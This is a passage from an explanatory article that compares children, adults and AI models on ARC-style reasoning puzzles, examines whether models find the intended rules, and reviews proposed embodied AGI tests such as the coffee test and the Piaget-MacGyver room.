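"Humans score 100%" therefore means that people can solve each game. Different people may have finished different games, and in many games most players may have failed. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that "humans reliably score >90%" on these games, but the published plays don't support that. OpenAI's estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games is much closer to the published results.

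Even that figure may be too high for a comparison with the models' official scores, which come from the harder semi-private games. ARC Prize hasn't released individual plays of those games.

In a sense, people also score 100% by definition, because the median finisher sets the standard for each level. momom2 complains in *momom2's Shortform* that this guarantees a high human score whatever share of people finish. That is a fair criticism of the headline score, but the requirement of two finishers still shows that people can work out every game without instructions.

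A ranking against individual players avoids these problems. *Tycho* (2026) describes one of the systems that later did well on the public games, and compares the system's runs with 340 of the human plays. The system outranks a person if it completes more levels of the same game, or the same number in fewer moves. One version used 57% of the baseline number of moves on the levels it completed, but another ranked higher against people because it completed four more levels. The ranking includes players who gave up, and it doesn't require choosing one player to represent all humans.

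*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) provides recordings of people thinking aloud as they play the games, with notes on their changing ideas about the rules. These recordings could help researchers learn why people fail, such as whether a player misunderstood a game or understood it but lost interest.

### Children and simplified ARC puzzles

Children are an interesting comparison because ARC is supposed to require only core knowledge, which even young children typically have. But Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam considered the ordinary puzzles too hard for children, so they created an easier version called KidsARC for *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?* (2024).

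Each KidsARC puzzle has one worked example instead of several. The *Simple* set uses three-by-three grids and ideas such as colour and position. The *Concept* set uses five-by-five grids and harder ideas, such as inside and outside. Visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 3 to 76, tried each puzzle once on a tablet. After exclusions, the researchers had results from 144 people for the Simple set and 88 for the Concept set.

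| Set | Ages 3–5 | Ages 6–8 | Ages 9–11 | Ages 12 and over | Average model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 17.2% | 49.8% | 73.9% | 80.4% | 33.2% |
| Concept | no data | 56.2% | 74.0% | 64.8% | 11.9% |

Children aged six and over did better than the average model on both sets, but the youngest children did worse. Their score of 17% suggests that core knowledge isn't enough to solve even very small ARC puzzles. A four-year-old knows what an object is and can tell inside from outside, but she may not yet be able to work out a relationship from one example and apply it to another. Earlier research on visual analogies found that children usually start to do this between the ages of six and eight.

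The drop from 74.0% to 64.8% in the oldest group probably doesn't mean adults are worse at these puzzles than ten-year-olds. The groups were small, the museum was noisy, and parents sometimes helped their children even though the researchers had asked them not to.

The researchers tested mostly open models available in 2023 and early 2024, along with GPT-3, GPT-4 and an early version of GPT-4 that could read images. Twenty-six models gave enough usable answers on the Simple set and 20 on the Concept set. The averages include many weak systems, and the GPT models were among the best. The results are therefore evidence about the typical language model of that period, but only weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

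In its analysis of errors, the most common mistake among children up to the age of eight was copying all or part of a grid they had been shown. For instance, after seeing a red square turn blue, a child given a red square in a different position might reproduce it instead of colouring it blue. Older children made this mistake much less often. Copying was also common among the models, although the GPT models rarely did it.

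People and models differed in their other errors. People often had the right idea but moved a square too far or forgot to change its colour. The models rarely made such near misses. They were more likely to overlay the grids on one another or do arithmetic with the numbers that stood for colours. In one case, a model subtracted 4 (teal) from 6 (purple) to get 2 (orange). So young children and models may have copied for different reasons.

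Adults also give wrong answers that copy a grid from the puzzle. In H-ARC, such copies made up 9.2% of people's wrong answers to evaluation tasks, compared with 3.5% for the GPT-4o system and 1.6% for a simple system using Claude 3.5. Most of the human copies reproduced the test input, which may just have been a quick way to give up. Copying alone is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons like a young child.

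In late 2025 a solver that doesn't use a language model scored 57.7% on the KidsARC puzzles, according to *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025). This is close to the scores of the six- to eight-year-olds. The solver could learn from one example that objects near the top of the grid mattered, but had trouble with ideas such as an object lying between two others.

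Children have also tried ARC puzzles in AI Puzzlers, an educational game described in the University of Washington's *This puzzle game shows kids how they're smarter than AI* (2025). They solve a puzzle, then ask chatbots to solve it and explain their answers. The chatbots nearly always failed at the time. The best models can now solve most ARC puzzles, so the game would need harder ones to show children where they still do better than AI.

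### The letter puzzles of the Amsterdam study

In December 2025, the University of Amsterdam announced that children had easily beaten AI in a reasoning challenge. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024), a study with the Santa Fe Institute, used strings of letters and symbols rather than ARC grids. Stevenson and colleagues chose text because language models had trouble with pictures, and strings of letters because children might not know the words in other verbal puzzles.

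In a typical puzzle, "a b" changes to "a c", and participants work out what "g h" changes to. The second letter moves one place along the alphabet, so the answer is "g i". Participants then solved similar puzzles with the Greek alphabet and with an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols, whose order they could see. Part of the invented alphabet ran @ % ! ^ #, so if "! ^" changes to "! #", then "@ %" changes to "@ !".

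The researchers tested 42 children aged seven to nine at a Dutch school and 62 adults online. Each of the four models answered about as many sets of questions as there were people in a group. There were five questions for each alphabet.

| Group | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children aged 7–9 | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
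| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The university's headline figures, 67% for children and 34% for AI, are for the symbols, with the four models averaged together. With ordinary letters the models averaged 73%, well above the children, and Llama also beat the children with Greek letters. The important result is that children and adults did about as well with unfamiliar symbols as with letters, while every model got worse.

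The models could still do parts of the task. They had no trouble repeating a symbol. When the researchers asked directly, Claude 3.5 could usually say which symbol came before or after another, but it had more difficulty using that information to solve an analogy. This suggests that the models relied partly on knowing the ordinary alphabet, whereas the children understood that any ordered list could serve as an alphabet.

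All four models dated from 2024, though the university called them "today's leading AI models". The researchers also limited each answer to ten tokens, so a model couldn't write out the list and count along it before answering, as reasoning models do. The paper cites a study in which GPT-4 solved similar puzzles with unfamiliar alphabets by writing and running code. The result is good evidence that these models, when they had to answer at once, transferred a rule less readily than eight-year-olds, but it doesn't show that the reasoning models available by December 2025 would have failed.

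### People and current models side by side

No published study appears to have tested children on ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3, or compared children with models released in 2026. There is therefore no direct evidence for claims that current models do worse or better than a child on ARC.

Where possible, the adult scores in the table below are averages with two attempts. The best models now score above the average adult on all three generations of ARC, though people and models usually faced different sets of tasks. It is less certain that the models also beat a capable, motivated individual. The two testers who scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1 did about as well as the best model, and nobody has published comparable scores for one person attempting a full hidden set of ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3.

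| Test | Children | Average adult | Tasks solved by someone in the panel | Best 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KidsARC Simple | 17% (3–5), 50% (6–8), 74% (9–11) | 80% (includes teenagers) | no data | no data |
| KidsARC Concept | 56% (6–8), 74% (9–11) | 65% (includes teenagers) | no data | no data |
| Letter puzzles with symbols (not ARC) | 67% (7–9) | 89% | no data | no data |
| ARC-AGI-1 | no data | 60% | 98% (at least one person) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
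| ARC-AGI-2 | no data | 60%, or at most about 53% on semi-private tasks | 100% (at least two people) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | no data | about 48% on public games (OpenAI's estimate) | 100% (at least two people) | 81.2% Standard (Claude Fable 5.2); 100% Provider Adapter (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

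## Whether models find the rule the puzzle intends

The best models now solve more ARC puzzles than the average adult, but a correct grid doesn't show which rule the solver used. Two or three examples usually fit several rules, and different rules can give the same answer for the test grid. If a model's rule worked only by coincidence, its score makes it look better at abstract reasoning than it is.

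### Testing one concept in many ways

In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) tried to rule out coincidental solutions by testing each concept repeatedly. A program that solves one counting puzzle may have used some other pattern in the grids, but if it solves many counting puzzles that look nothing alike, it probably can count. The researchers chose 16 concepts, such as "copy", "count" and "inside and outside", and wrote ten puzzles for each by hand. Every puzzle has three test grids, so the benchmark has 480 test grids in all.

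In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape. In another, it keeps the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two. The solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left half if they aren't. A program that can only match shapes might solve the first puzzle but not the other two.

The puzzles are deliberately easier than those in ARC, and people averaged 91% with three attempts at each test grid. The winning program from the 2020 ARC contest, which searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations, averaged 51%. Its results ranged from 23% on copying to 77% on extending lines to a boundary, while people scored at least 83% on every concept. A text-only version of GPT-4 averaged 19%.

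Testing by concept doesn't exclude every shortcut. Moskvichev and colleagues found a few puzzles with more than one reasonable answer, and a few where copying the test grid gives the correct answer.

### Asking for the rule

A more direct check is to ask the solver what rule it found. Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, treating each of ConceptARC's 480 test grids as a separate puzzle. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all reasoning models from 2025. Each model had one attempt per puzzle and had to give both a rule and an output grid.

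The models received the puzzles as images or as text in which a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. In some runs they could also write and run Python code. The human results came from unpublished data from the 2023 study, in which people saw images and drew their answers. People got 73% right on the first attempt, and were asked for a rule only after a correct answer.

A member of the group sorted each rule into one of three categories, and a second member reviewed the decision. An intended rule fits the examples and uses the concept the puzzle's author had in mind. An unintended rule also fits the examples but relies on something else. A wrong rule doesn't fit the examples.

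Three models gave different rules for one puzzle. The intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated it. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour digit, and remove the first two. This fitted every example but gave the wrong answer for the test grid. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which didn't fit the examples.

These judgements are partly subjective. When four members of the group independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of members agreed on about 85% of them on average.

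### A right answer from an unintended rule

In another puzzle, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude got the right answer with a much stranger rule. It looked for the digits that occurred least often. If there was only one, it chose that one, and if there were several, it chose the second smallest. The invented rows below show how this can work.

| | Row as digits | Middle square | Answer from Claude's rule |
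|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 3 6 | 3 | 3 (all occur once, and 3 is second smallest) |
| Example 2 | 4 4 2 4 4 | 2 | 2 (occurs least often) |
| Test | 8 5 1 | 5 | 5 (second smallest) |
| Another possible test | 3 1 8 | 1 | 3 (wrong) |

A person looking at the first row sees a blue, a green and a magenta square, and would not think of green as "second smallest", because colours have no such order. The digits that stand for them are arbitrary labels. If ARC had used 7 for green, Claude's rule would have picked magenta in the first example and failed, while the intended rule would still have worked.

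Other unintended rules used features of the picture that happened to go with the right answer:

- In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom one as the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked for all three test grids, but it would fail if the bottom shape were solid and a thin one lay on top.
- In a puzzle about removing stray squares, o3 recoloured each square to match the majority of its four neighbours, without identifying the objects that were supposed to remain.
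- In a puzzle where a cyan line belonged either at the top or on the right, o3 decided between them by checking whether the grid already contained cyan. With only two plausible answers, such a rule is right about half the time.

Some of the rules in this category seem better than the label suggests. For one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule turned magenta squares black if they touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The group treated this as a substitute for the idea of containment. But "connected to the edge" is a reasonable definition of "outside a closed shape", and the rule would probably work for closed shapes of any size. It is less humanlike than the intended rule, but it doesn't work by coincidence.

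### How often each kind of rule occurred

The table shows results for models that could use Python, at medium reasoning effort. The last four columns divide up the correct grids only.

| Solver and input | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
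| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

When the puzzles were given as text, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% of people's. Some of the people's correct grids came without a usable rule. If all of those had really come from unintended or wrong rules, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since the figure is only 9% among the human grids with a usable rule, but the real difference may be smaller than 27% against 7%. The image results for Gemini and Claude are much less certain because they rest on only about 30 correct grids each.

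Models used unintended rules most often in puzzles about overlapping shapes. When these puzzles were given as text, 71% of the models' rules that fitted the examples were unintended, and few mentioned one shape lying on top of another. Across all the concepts, people more often described their rules with words such as "object", "shape" and "line", while models more often used "cell", "row" and "value".

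Unintended rules also led to many wrong answers. The published percentages imply that o3 produced the correct grid for 96% of the text puzzles where it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% where it stated an unintended one. Checking a single test grid therefore misses more than half of o3's unintended rules.

### Why text and images mislead in opposite directions

The next table compares each model's accuracy with the share of all 480 puzzles for which it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct. The text figures for intended rules are calculated from the published percentages.

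| Model with Python | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

o3 and Gemini solved text puzzles much more often than they found the intended rule, because some unintended rules also gave correct grids. Claude showed no such gap. It stated the intended rule about as often as o3, even though o3 was 20 points more accurate. It often found the right rule but made a mistake in the grid or wrote it in the wrong format. When it worked without Python, accepting other formats would have raised its score from 60.2% to 72.5%.

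When puzzles were shown as images, a model could describe the intended rule correctly and still fail to draw the result. Without Python, o3's accuracy fell from 77.1% with text to 5.6% with images, and the other two models did no better. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. When Gemini could use Python, 77% of its usable answers to image puzzles contained such errors, as did about half of o3's. Python helped o3 considerably, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to measure the grid.

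The models found the intended rule in image puzzles more often than their accuracy suggests, but less often than in text puzzles. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the image puzzles, compared with 57% of the text puzzles. It may have failed on some puzzles because it misread the examples.

When o3 received the puzzles as text, giving it more time to reason did little to help it find the intended rule. Without Python, moving from low to medium reasoning effort raised its accuracy from 68.3% to 77.1%, but the share of puzzles for which it stated the intended rule rose only from about 54% to 55%. The share with an unintended rule that fitted the examples rose from about 21% to 28%. These figures come from one run at each setting, so the exact changes are uncertain, but they suggest that the extra reasoning mainly helped o3 find more unintended rules.

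### Familiarity with ARC's format

A model that has trained on many ARC puzzles may also have learned patterns specific to the way developers write them as text. Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code unprompted, a sign that it had trained on the puzzles, but Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

Mitchell's group made a rough estimate with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They replaced each digit in the public ARC evaluation puzzles with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, and left everything else unchanged. Averaged over two runs, the model's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

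The group concluded that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the digits. This is plausible, since replacing the labels doesn't change a puzzle's logic. But digits may also help a model that has never seen ARC. For example, ARC writes black squares, which are usually the background, as 0, and a zero suggests an empty square in a way that an exclamation mark doesn't. The experiment was preliminary and doesn't separate these explanations, but under either one, part of the score depended on the choice of labels. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the unfamiliar notation.

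### Wrong theories in the ARC-AGI-3 games

Games can show a wrong rule developing over many moves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, analyzes 160 replays by models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had scored below 1%. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They identified three common kinds of error.

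The most common failure was to understand what a move did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 had worked out how to turn the container by its fourth step and had seen the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan.

Models also mistook new games for existing ones. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about combining keys, for the arcade game Breakout because of a vague resemblance, and wasted moves testing Breakout's rules. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's reasoning that "the central object might be the ball".

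The third error was to win a level without learning how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, which worked because the level was so simple. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. Its first win resembles a correct grid produced by an unintended rule, except that the mistake became clear on the next level.

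The two models tended to fail differently. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and kept it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including some correct ones, but didn't commit to them. In the game ar25, it described the central mechanic, mirrored movement, and then went on comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

The analysis gives examples of errors but doesn't report how often each occurred or compare the models with people who failed the same games. The scored run didn't reveal GPT-5.5's reasoning, so ARC Prize took it from a separate run with a setup that encouraged the model to describe its thinking. That setup may have changed how the model played.

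OpenAI later blamed much of the confusion of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. This could help explain why GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, and could also explain some failures to carry a lesson from one level to the next. It is a weaker explanation for Opus's mistake in ka59, where the problem seems to have been that the model retained its theory. Because OpenAI ran its experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, the results don't show how many of the errors in the 160 replays better memory would have prevented.

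### Whether a stated rule is the one the model used

All of this evidence depends on models' descriptions of their own reasoning. A model might solve a puzzle one way and then write down a different rule that also fits. Mitchell's group checked whether each output grid followed from the stated rule. For every model, it did in at least 92% of the cases they could judge.

This check can't show which rule a model used when the intended and unintended rules produce the same correct grid. Wrong grids provide better evidence. For about half of o3's wrong answers to text puzzles, the rule it stated was unintended but fitted all the examples. If o3 had used the intended rule and only described it badly, most of those grids should have been right.

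A model's rule for a puzzle can also change from one run to the next. The group ran 48 of the puzzles three times, and each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of the cases the group could compare. The overall percentages stayed fairly stable, so the results are better evidence of how often a model uses unintended rules than of how it understands any one puzzle.

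People describe their reasoning badly too. Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 55 of their 482 original participants for empty or meaningless explanations, such as "Nice". A person who writes nothing useful may still have understood the puzzle, and so may a model. The comparison is also uneven because people saw colours and the models read digits. Given digits, people might notice numerical patterns too. Mitchell's group accepts that nobody has tested this, but replies that developers and ARC Prize have used scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike reasoning. How models solve that version therefore matters for judging the claim.

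### Newer models

The three models in the ConceptARC study are much weaker at ARC than the best models of late 2026, and the researchers didn't test o3 at its highest effort. Newer models may find the intended rules more often. ARC Prize's observations of the games give some reason to think so, though they are much less systematic than the study.

According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.8 treated the games as objects and systems, while Opus 4.7 had treated them as pictures. Opus 4.8 still pursued a wrong sub-goal after succeeding on early levels. The Decoder reported that in July, Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out its own equations for reflections. GPT-6 Astra later planned its moves in a similar shorthand.

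A model that finishes every level of a game has passed a test much like ConceptARC's. Later levels combine the same rules in new ways, so a theory that worked by luck on the first level will usually fail on a later one. Near-perfect scores on hidden games are therefore good evidence that the rules the best models infer are correct and apply beyond a single level.

They are weaker evidence that the rules are humanlike. ARC Prize quotes a note in which Astra recorded a game's controls as "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", a list of operations and coordinates. A person would more likely think of a button that shortens one arm and another that turns it. Astra's version works just as well for winning the game, which may be enough for a test of AGI. The difference matters more when people have to work with a model and need to understand its reasoning and predict where it will go wrong.

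## Proposed tests that need a body

ARC's puzzles and games take place on a screen, but several older proposals would send a machine into a house, a classroom or a room full of objects. Most date from 2009 to 2012, when a small group of researchers was trying to agree on what would count as AGI, by which they meant a machine with the general intelligence found in people. The researchers described the tasks vividly but left many of the rules unspecified.

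### The coffee test

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in a 2007 interview that no robot would ever be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Two years later, a participant in a workshop at the University of Tennessee turned this remark into a test, which the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* describes. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives an almost identical version.

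The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The team leaves the robot at the front door. The robot must ring or knock, explain itself, and wait to be invited in. Then it must find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

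Adams and colleagues added complications. The robot may have knocked on the wrong door, or the householder may be out or refuse to let it in. It must understand pointing gestures and avoid bumping into furniture or pets. If part of the equipment is missing, it has to work out whether the rest will still work. A drip pot works without its top, but a percolator doesn't.

Neither version specifies a judge, a time limit or a number of houses. The nearest thing to a pass mark is the proposer's guess that a ten-year-old, after a week of practice in various homes, could make coffee in the vast majority of others.

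*The Architecture of Human-Like General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Iklé and Wigmore, 2012) describes a coffee test, in which a robot goes into an average American house and figures out how to make coffee. It has to identify the coffee machine, learn what the buttons do and find the coffee in the cabinet. MIRI presented the test in 2013 as a possible definition of AGI, but the chapter lists it only as a measure of partial progress and warns that many researchers would expect a specialised system to be able to pass it.

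### Passing without general intelligence

The proposer of the coffee test thought cheating would cost too much. A programmer could hand-code most of the skills, but "it would be much cheaper simply to build a coffeemaker into the robot". The only economical way to pass would therefore be to build a robot that could learn, and such a robot could learn any similar chore.

This argument assumes that the builder wants to make coffee cheaply. A company that wants to announce AGI may spend far more, and it can now train a neural network on recordings of many kitchens instead of coding each movement by hand.

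Whether a robot could use a built-in coffeemaker depends on the wording of the test. The 2009 version required the robot to locate "coffee-making supplies and equipment", which could include its own. The 2012 version added the word "local". Neither version explicitly forbids a person from controlling the robot remotely, since the ban on assistance covers only physical help.

The table lists a shortcut for each of four steps and a rule that would prevent it. The published versions don't mention spills, but a robot is likely to spill when it pours from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup.

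| Step | What it tests | Possible shortcut | Rule to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering an unknown house | Conversation, social judgement, safe movement | A hidden operator speaks and steers | Observers monitor the robot's connection and allow no human input except the householder's |
| Finding the machine and the coffee | Searching, following directions and gestures | The team scans the house beforehand or picks similar kitchens | An outside body chooses varied homes at random and reveals each address on the day |
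| Working out the controls | Physical reasoning, applying knowledge of other machines | The robot brings its own machine | It must use the householder's equipment, and in some homes a part is missing |
| Recovering from a spill | Noticing a failure, changing the plan | The robot repeats a clean-up routine for one kind of spill | Examiners cause a different mishap in each home without warning |

A robot that asks the householder which button to press at every stage needs little understanding of coffee machines. A fair rule would let her say where things are and how she likes her coffee, but not how to operate the machine.

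Training on similar kitchens is harder to deal with. The rules can't reasonably ban practice, since the ten-year-old gets a week of it and has handled cups for years. A better remedy is to add a second chore, chosen by the examiner that morning, such as boiling an egg or changing a vacuum cleaner bag. This would directly test the claim that a robot able to make coffee anywhere could learn other household tasks.

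The number of homes also affects the result. Suppose a robot can make coffee in 70% of homes. If examiners test it in only one, it has a 70% chance of passing. If they use ten homes and require nine successes, its chance falls to about 15%, while a child who succeeds in 95% of homes still has a 91% chance.

McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, objects to all tests of this kind. He argues that success at a single task can't show that a machine adapts to unforeseen situations, that a pass-or-fail result gives little information about how good the machine is, and that human judges are subjective and expensive. The unannounced chore partly answers the objection about adaptation, and reporting the share of homes answers the one about pass-or-fail results. The test would still be expensive, since someone has to recruit householders and send observers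 to every home.

### The robot college student

Goertzel also proposed a much longer test. He would accept that AGI exists when a robot can enrol in a human university, take classes in the same way as people, and earn a degree. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) specify that the university must judge the robot exactly as it would a human student. They regard this, like the Turing test, as a test of finished human-level AGI rather than a measure of progress towards it.

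The university supplies the tasks, the judges and the pass mark, so nobody has to invent them. But the proposal doesn't specify which degree the student must take. A distance-learning degree in history may require only reading and writing, which a student could do without a body. A chemistry degree involves handling glassware, and a geology degree may involve climbing over rocks. Builders would pick history if they could choose, so an outside examiner should choose a course that includes laboratory or field work.

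A degree also takes several years, and a developer may replace the robot's model many times before graduation. If each new model has already been trained on the next year's textbooks, the robot may graduate without learning much from its classes. Examiners could prevent this by freezing the model at enrolment, so that it has to learn and remember the course as a student does. This would be hard for current systems, because storing long-term memories was among the most serious weaknesses Hendrycks and colleagues found in them.

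MIRI thought earning a university degree would probably be harder for a machine than making coffee. That order now looks doubtful, because a language model can do much of the written work for a degree but can't physically make coffee.

### Preschool and high school

Adams and colleagues wanted tests for machines that were still far from human-level AGI. They arranged several scenarios to follow child development from infancy to adulthood. In one, a machine learns video games that its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controller. ARC-AGI-3 later tested much the same ability.

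The preschool scenario uses either a robot in a real room or a simulated agent in a virtual one. It has blocks, balls, objects to handle, and a circle of chairs where people sit and talk with the machine. Teachers give it tasks adapted from those that psychologists use with young children:

- Sam sees Ben put a red ball in a red box. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam returns, the machine has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.
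- A teacher moves the robot's body into a pose. The robot stands up normally, then has to repeat the pose.
- The machine learns to build a block pyramid from demonstrations and rewards. It should learn faster when the teacher also gives spoken instructions.

Only the second of these tasks clearly needs a physical body. A simulated agent could do the others. The ball question would also work as a written question, which a model could answer from similar stories in its training data.

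The high-school scenario removes most of the physical difficulty. The machine attends a real class as a character in a virtual classroom, shown on a big screen. Equipment in the room turns speech, gestures and movements into symbols, so the machine doesn't have to see, hear or keep its balance. If the equipment isn't good enough, staff do this work without the students' knowledge. Examiners assess the machine's academic progress and how it approaches problems. They can also survey its classmates about its social behaviour and measure whether its presence affects their learning.

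The hidden staff could make the machine look more capable than it is if they recorded only the relevant noises and movements in the classroom, because picking those out is part of the machine's task. To prevent this, the staff would have to follow fixed rules about what to record, including irrelevant events.

Neither scenario has a single pass mark. Adams and colleagues list 14 areas of competence, including memory, planning, social interaction and physical skill. They would call it very substantial progress if a system did well on tasks covering half of these areas in several scenarios, and would consider a system that did so for 90% of them almost an AGI.

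A builder could bundle a separate program for each task. The proposed remedy is a few dozen broad, related tasks in a setting that the builder doesn't know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool.

Goertzel, who co-wrote the roadmap, also argued with Iklé and Wigmore that partial progress toward human-level AGI may be almost impossible to measure. In their example, human-level AGI needs ten components working closely together. With eight of them, the system is badly impaired, and with six it can hardly do anything. A simple program written for one task will beat the six-component system at that task, so the narrow program would score higher than the unfinished AGI on a test of partial progress.

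They offer this as an unproven hypothesis. Any project with poor results could also use it as an excuse, since its system might be nearly finished and still look unimpressive. Language models are evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% across ten equally weighted abilities. A 30-point gain requires improvement in at least three abilities, so a system can become noticeably more general while it is still far from complete.

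### The Piaget-MacGyver room

*Psychometric Artificial General Intelligence* (Bringsjord and Licato, 2012) proposes a test meant to prevent builders from preparing for a particular task. It is named after Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, and MacGyver, a television hero who escapes trouble by improvising with whatever is at hand.

The machine's builders receive a list of what is in the room, such as weights, marbles, magnets, familiar shapes and human assistants, but they don't learn what the machine will have to do with them. An examiner playing the part of Piaget invents a test from these contents, and the machine must solve it by any method. Bringsjord and Licato would call a machine generally intelligent if and only if it could pass every test that an examiner could construct from the contents.

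The main example is one of Piaget's own experiments. A board has coloured sectors with a card on each, and a metal rod spins at its centre. The rod always stops pointing at the two cards with stars, even after someone moves them to other sectors. The subject has to explain why. The answer is that the star cards have magnets hidden in wax.

A child may suggest that the star cards are heavier. She tests this by adding a weight to a different card, which should change where the rod stops if weight is the cause. The rod still points to the stars, so she can reject the idea. She may then remember how a magnet pulled a paper clip across a table and wonder whether something similar is happening here. Bringsjord and Licato consider this combination of analogy and testing central to general intelligence.

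Requiring a machine to pass every possible test is too strict to apply. Nobody could run all the tests, and a clever examiner could build some that most adults would fail. A practical version would give the machine a random sample of tests that most adults can solve and compare its success rate with theirs.

McPherson includes the room among the tests he criticises for using a single task. This seems unfair, because the builders don't know the task, and he praises benchmarks such as ARC for that feature. *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses the same rule in its "Turing-AGI Test" of useful work, in which a judge can design any task without revealing it beforehand.

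Bringsjord's laboratory later built a simulated alternative, PAGI World. According to the RAIR Lab, an outside program controls an agent in a two-dimensional world. A simulation makes it easy to repeat a test under identical conditions, but it leaves out many of the difficulties of handling real objects.

### Whether AGI needs a body

Bringsjord and Licato think that moving objects in a planned way is part of general intelligence, though a machine needn't move them as gracefully as a person. According to *MacGyver Problems*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wanted to broaden the Turing test beyond language and creativity as early as 1991. His version required a machine to match what people can do in the physical world as well as what they can say.

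The amount of physical work in the economy is another reason to use a test that requires a body. Nilsson proposed judging AI by the jobs it could do and gave a sample of 22 occupations, which the Foresight Institute reproduces. At least eight are mainly manual, including dishwasher, roofer's helper and small engine repairer. A machine that can only write and talk can't do those jobs.

Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, exclude motor skills from their definition. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) similarly argues that physical abilities make a system more general but aren't a prerequisite for AGI. IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) also defines AGI by cognitive abilities. Even Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who proposed judging AGI by the real work it does, writes of an "agent or robot" and calls what it must be able to do "murky".

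The best argument against tests that need a body is that a physical failure may have nothing to do with intelligence. Nicholas Cassimatis, a cognitive scientist writing in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), points out that a machine without a face or hands might converse less well than a person because it can't gesture. In the coffee test, a robot with weak fingers could fully understand the coffee machine and still fail to open the coffee jar.

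A woman paralysed in an accident can't make coffee, but she is no less intelligent than she was before. She could probably talk someone else through making it in a kitchen neither of them had seen.

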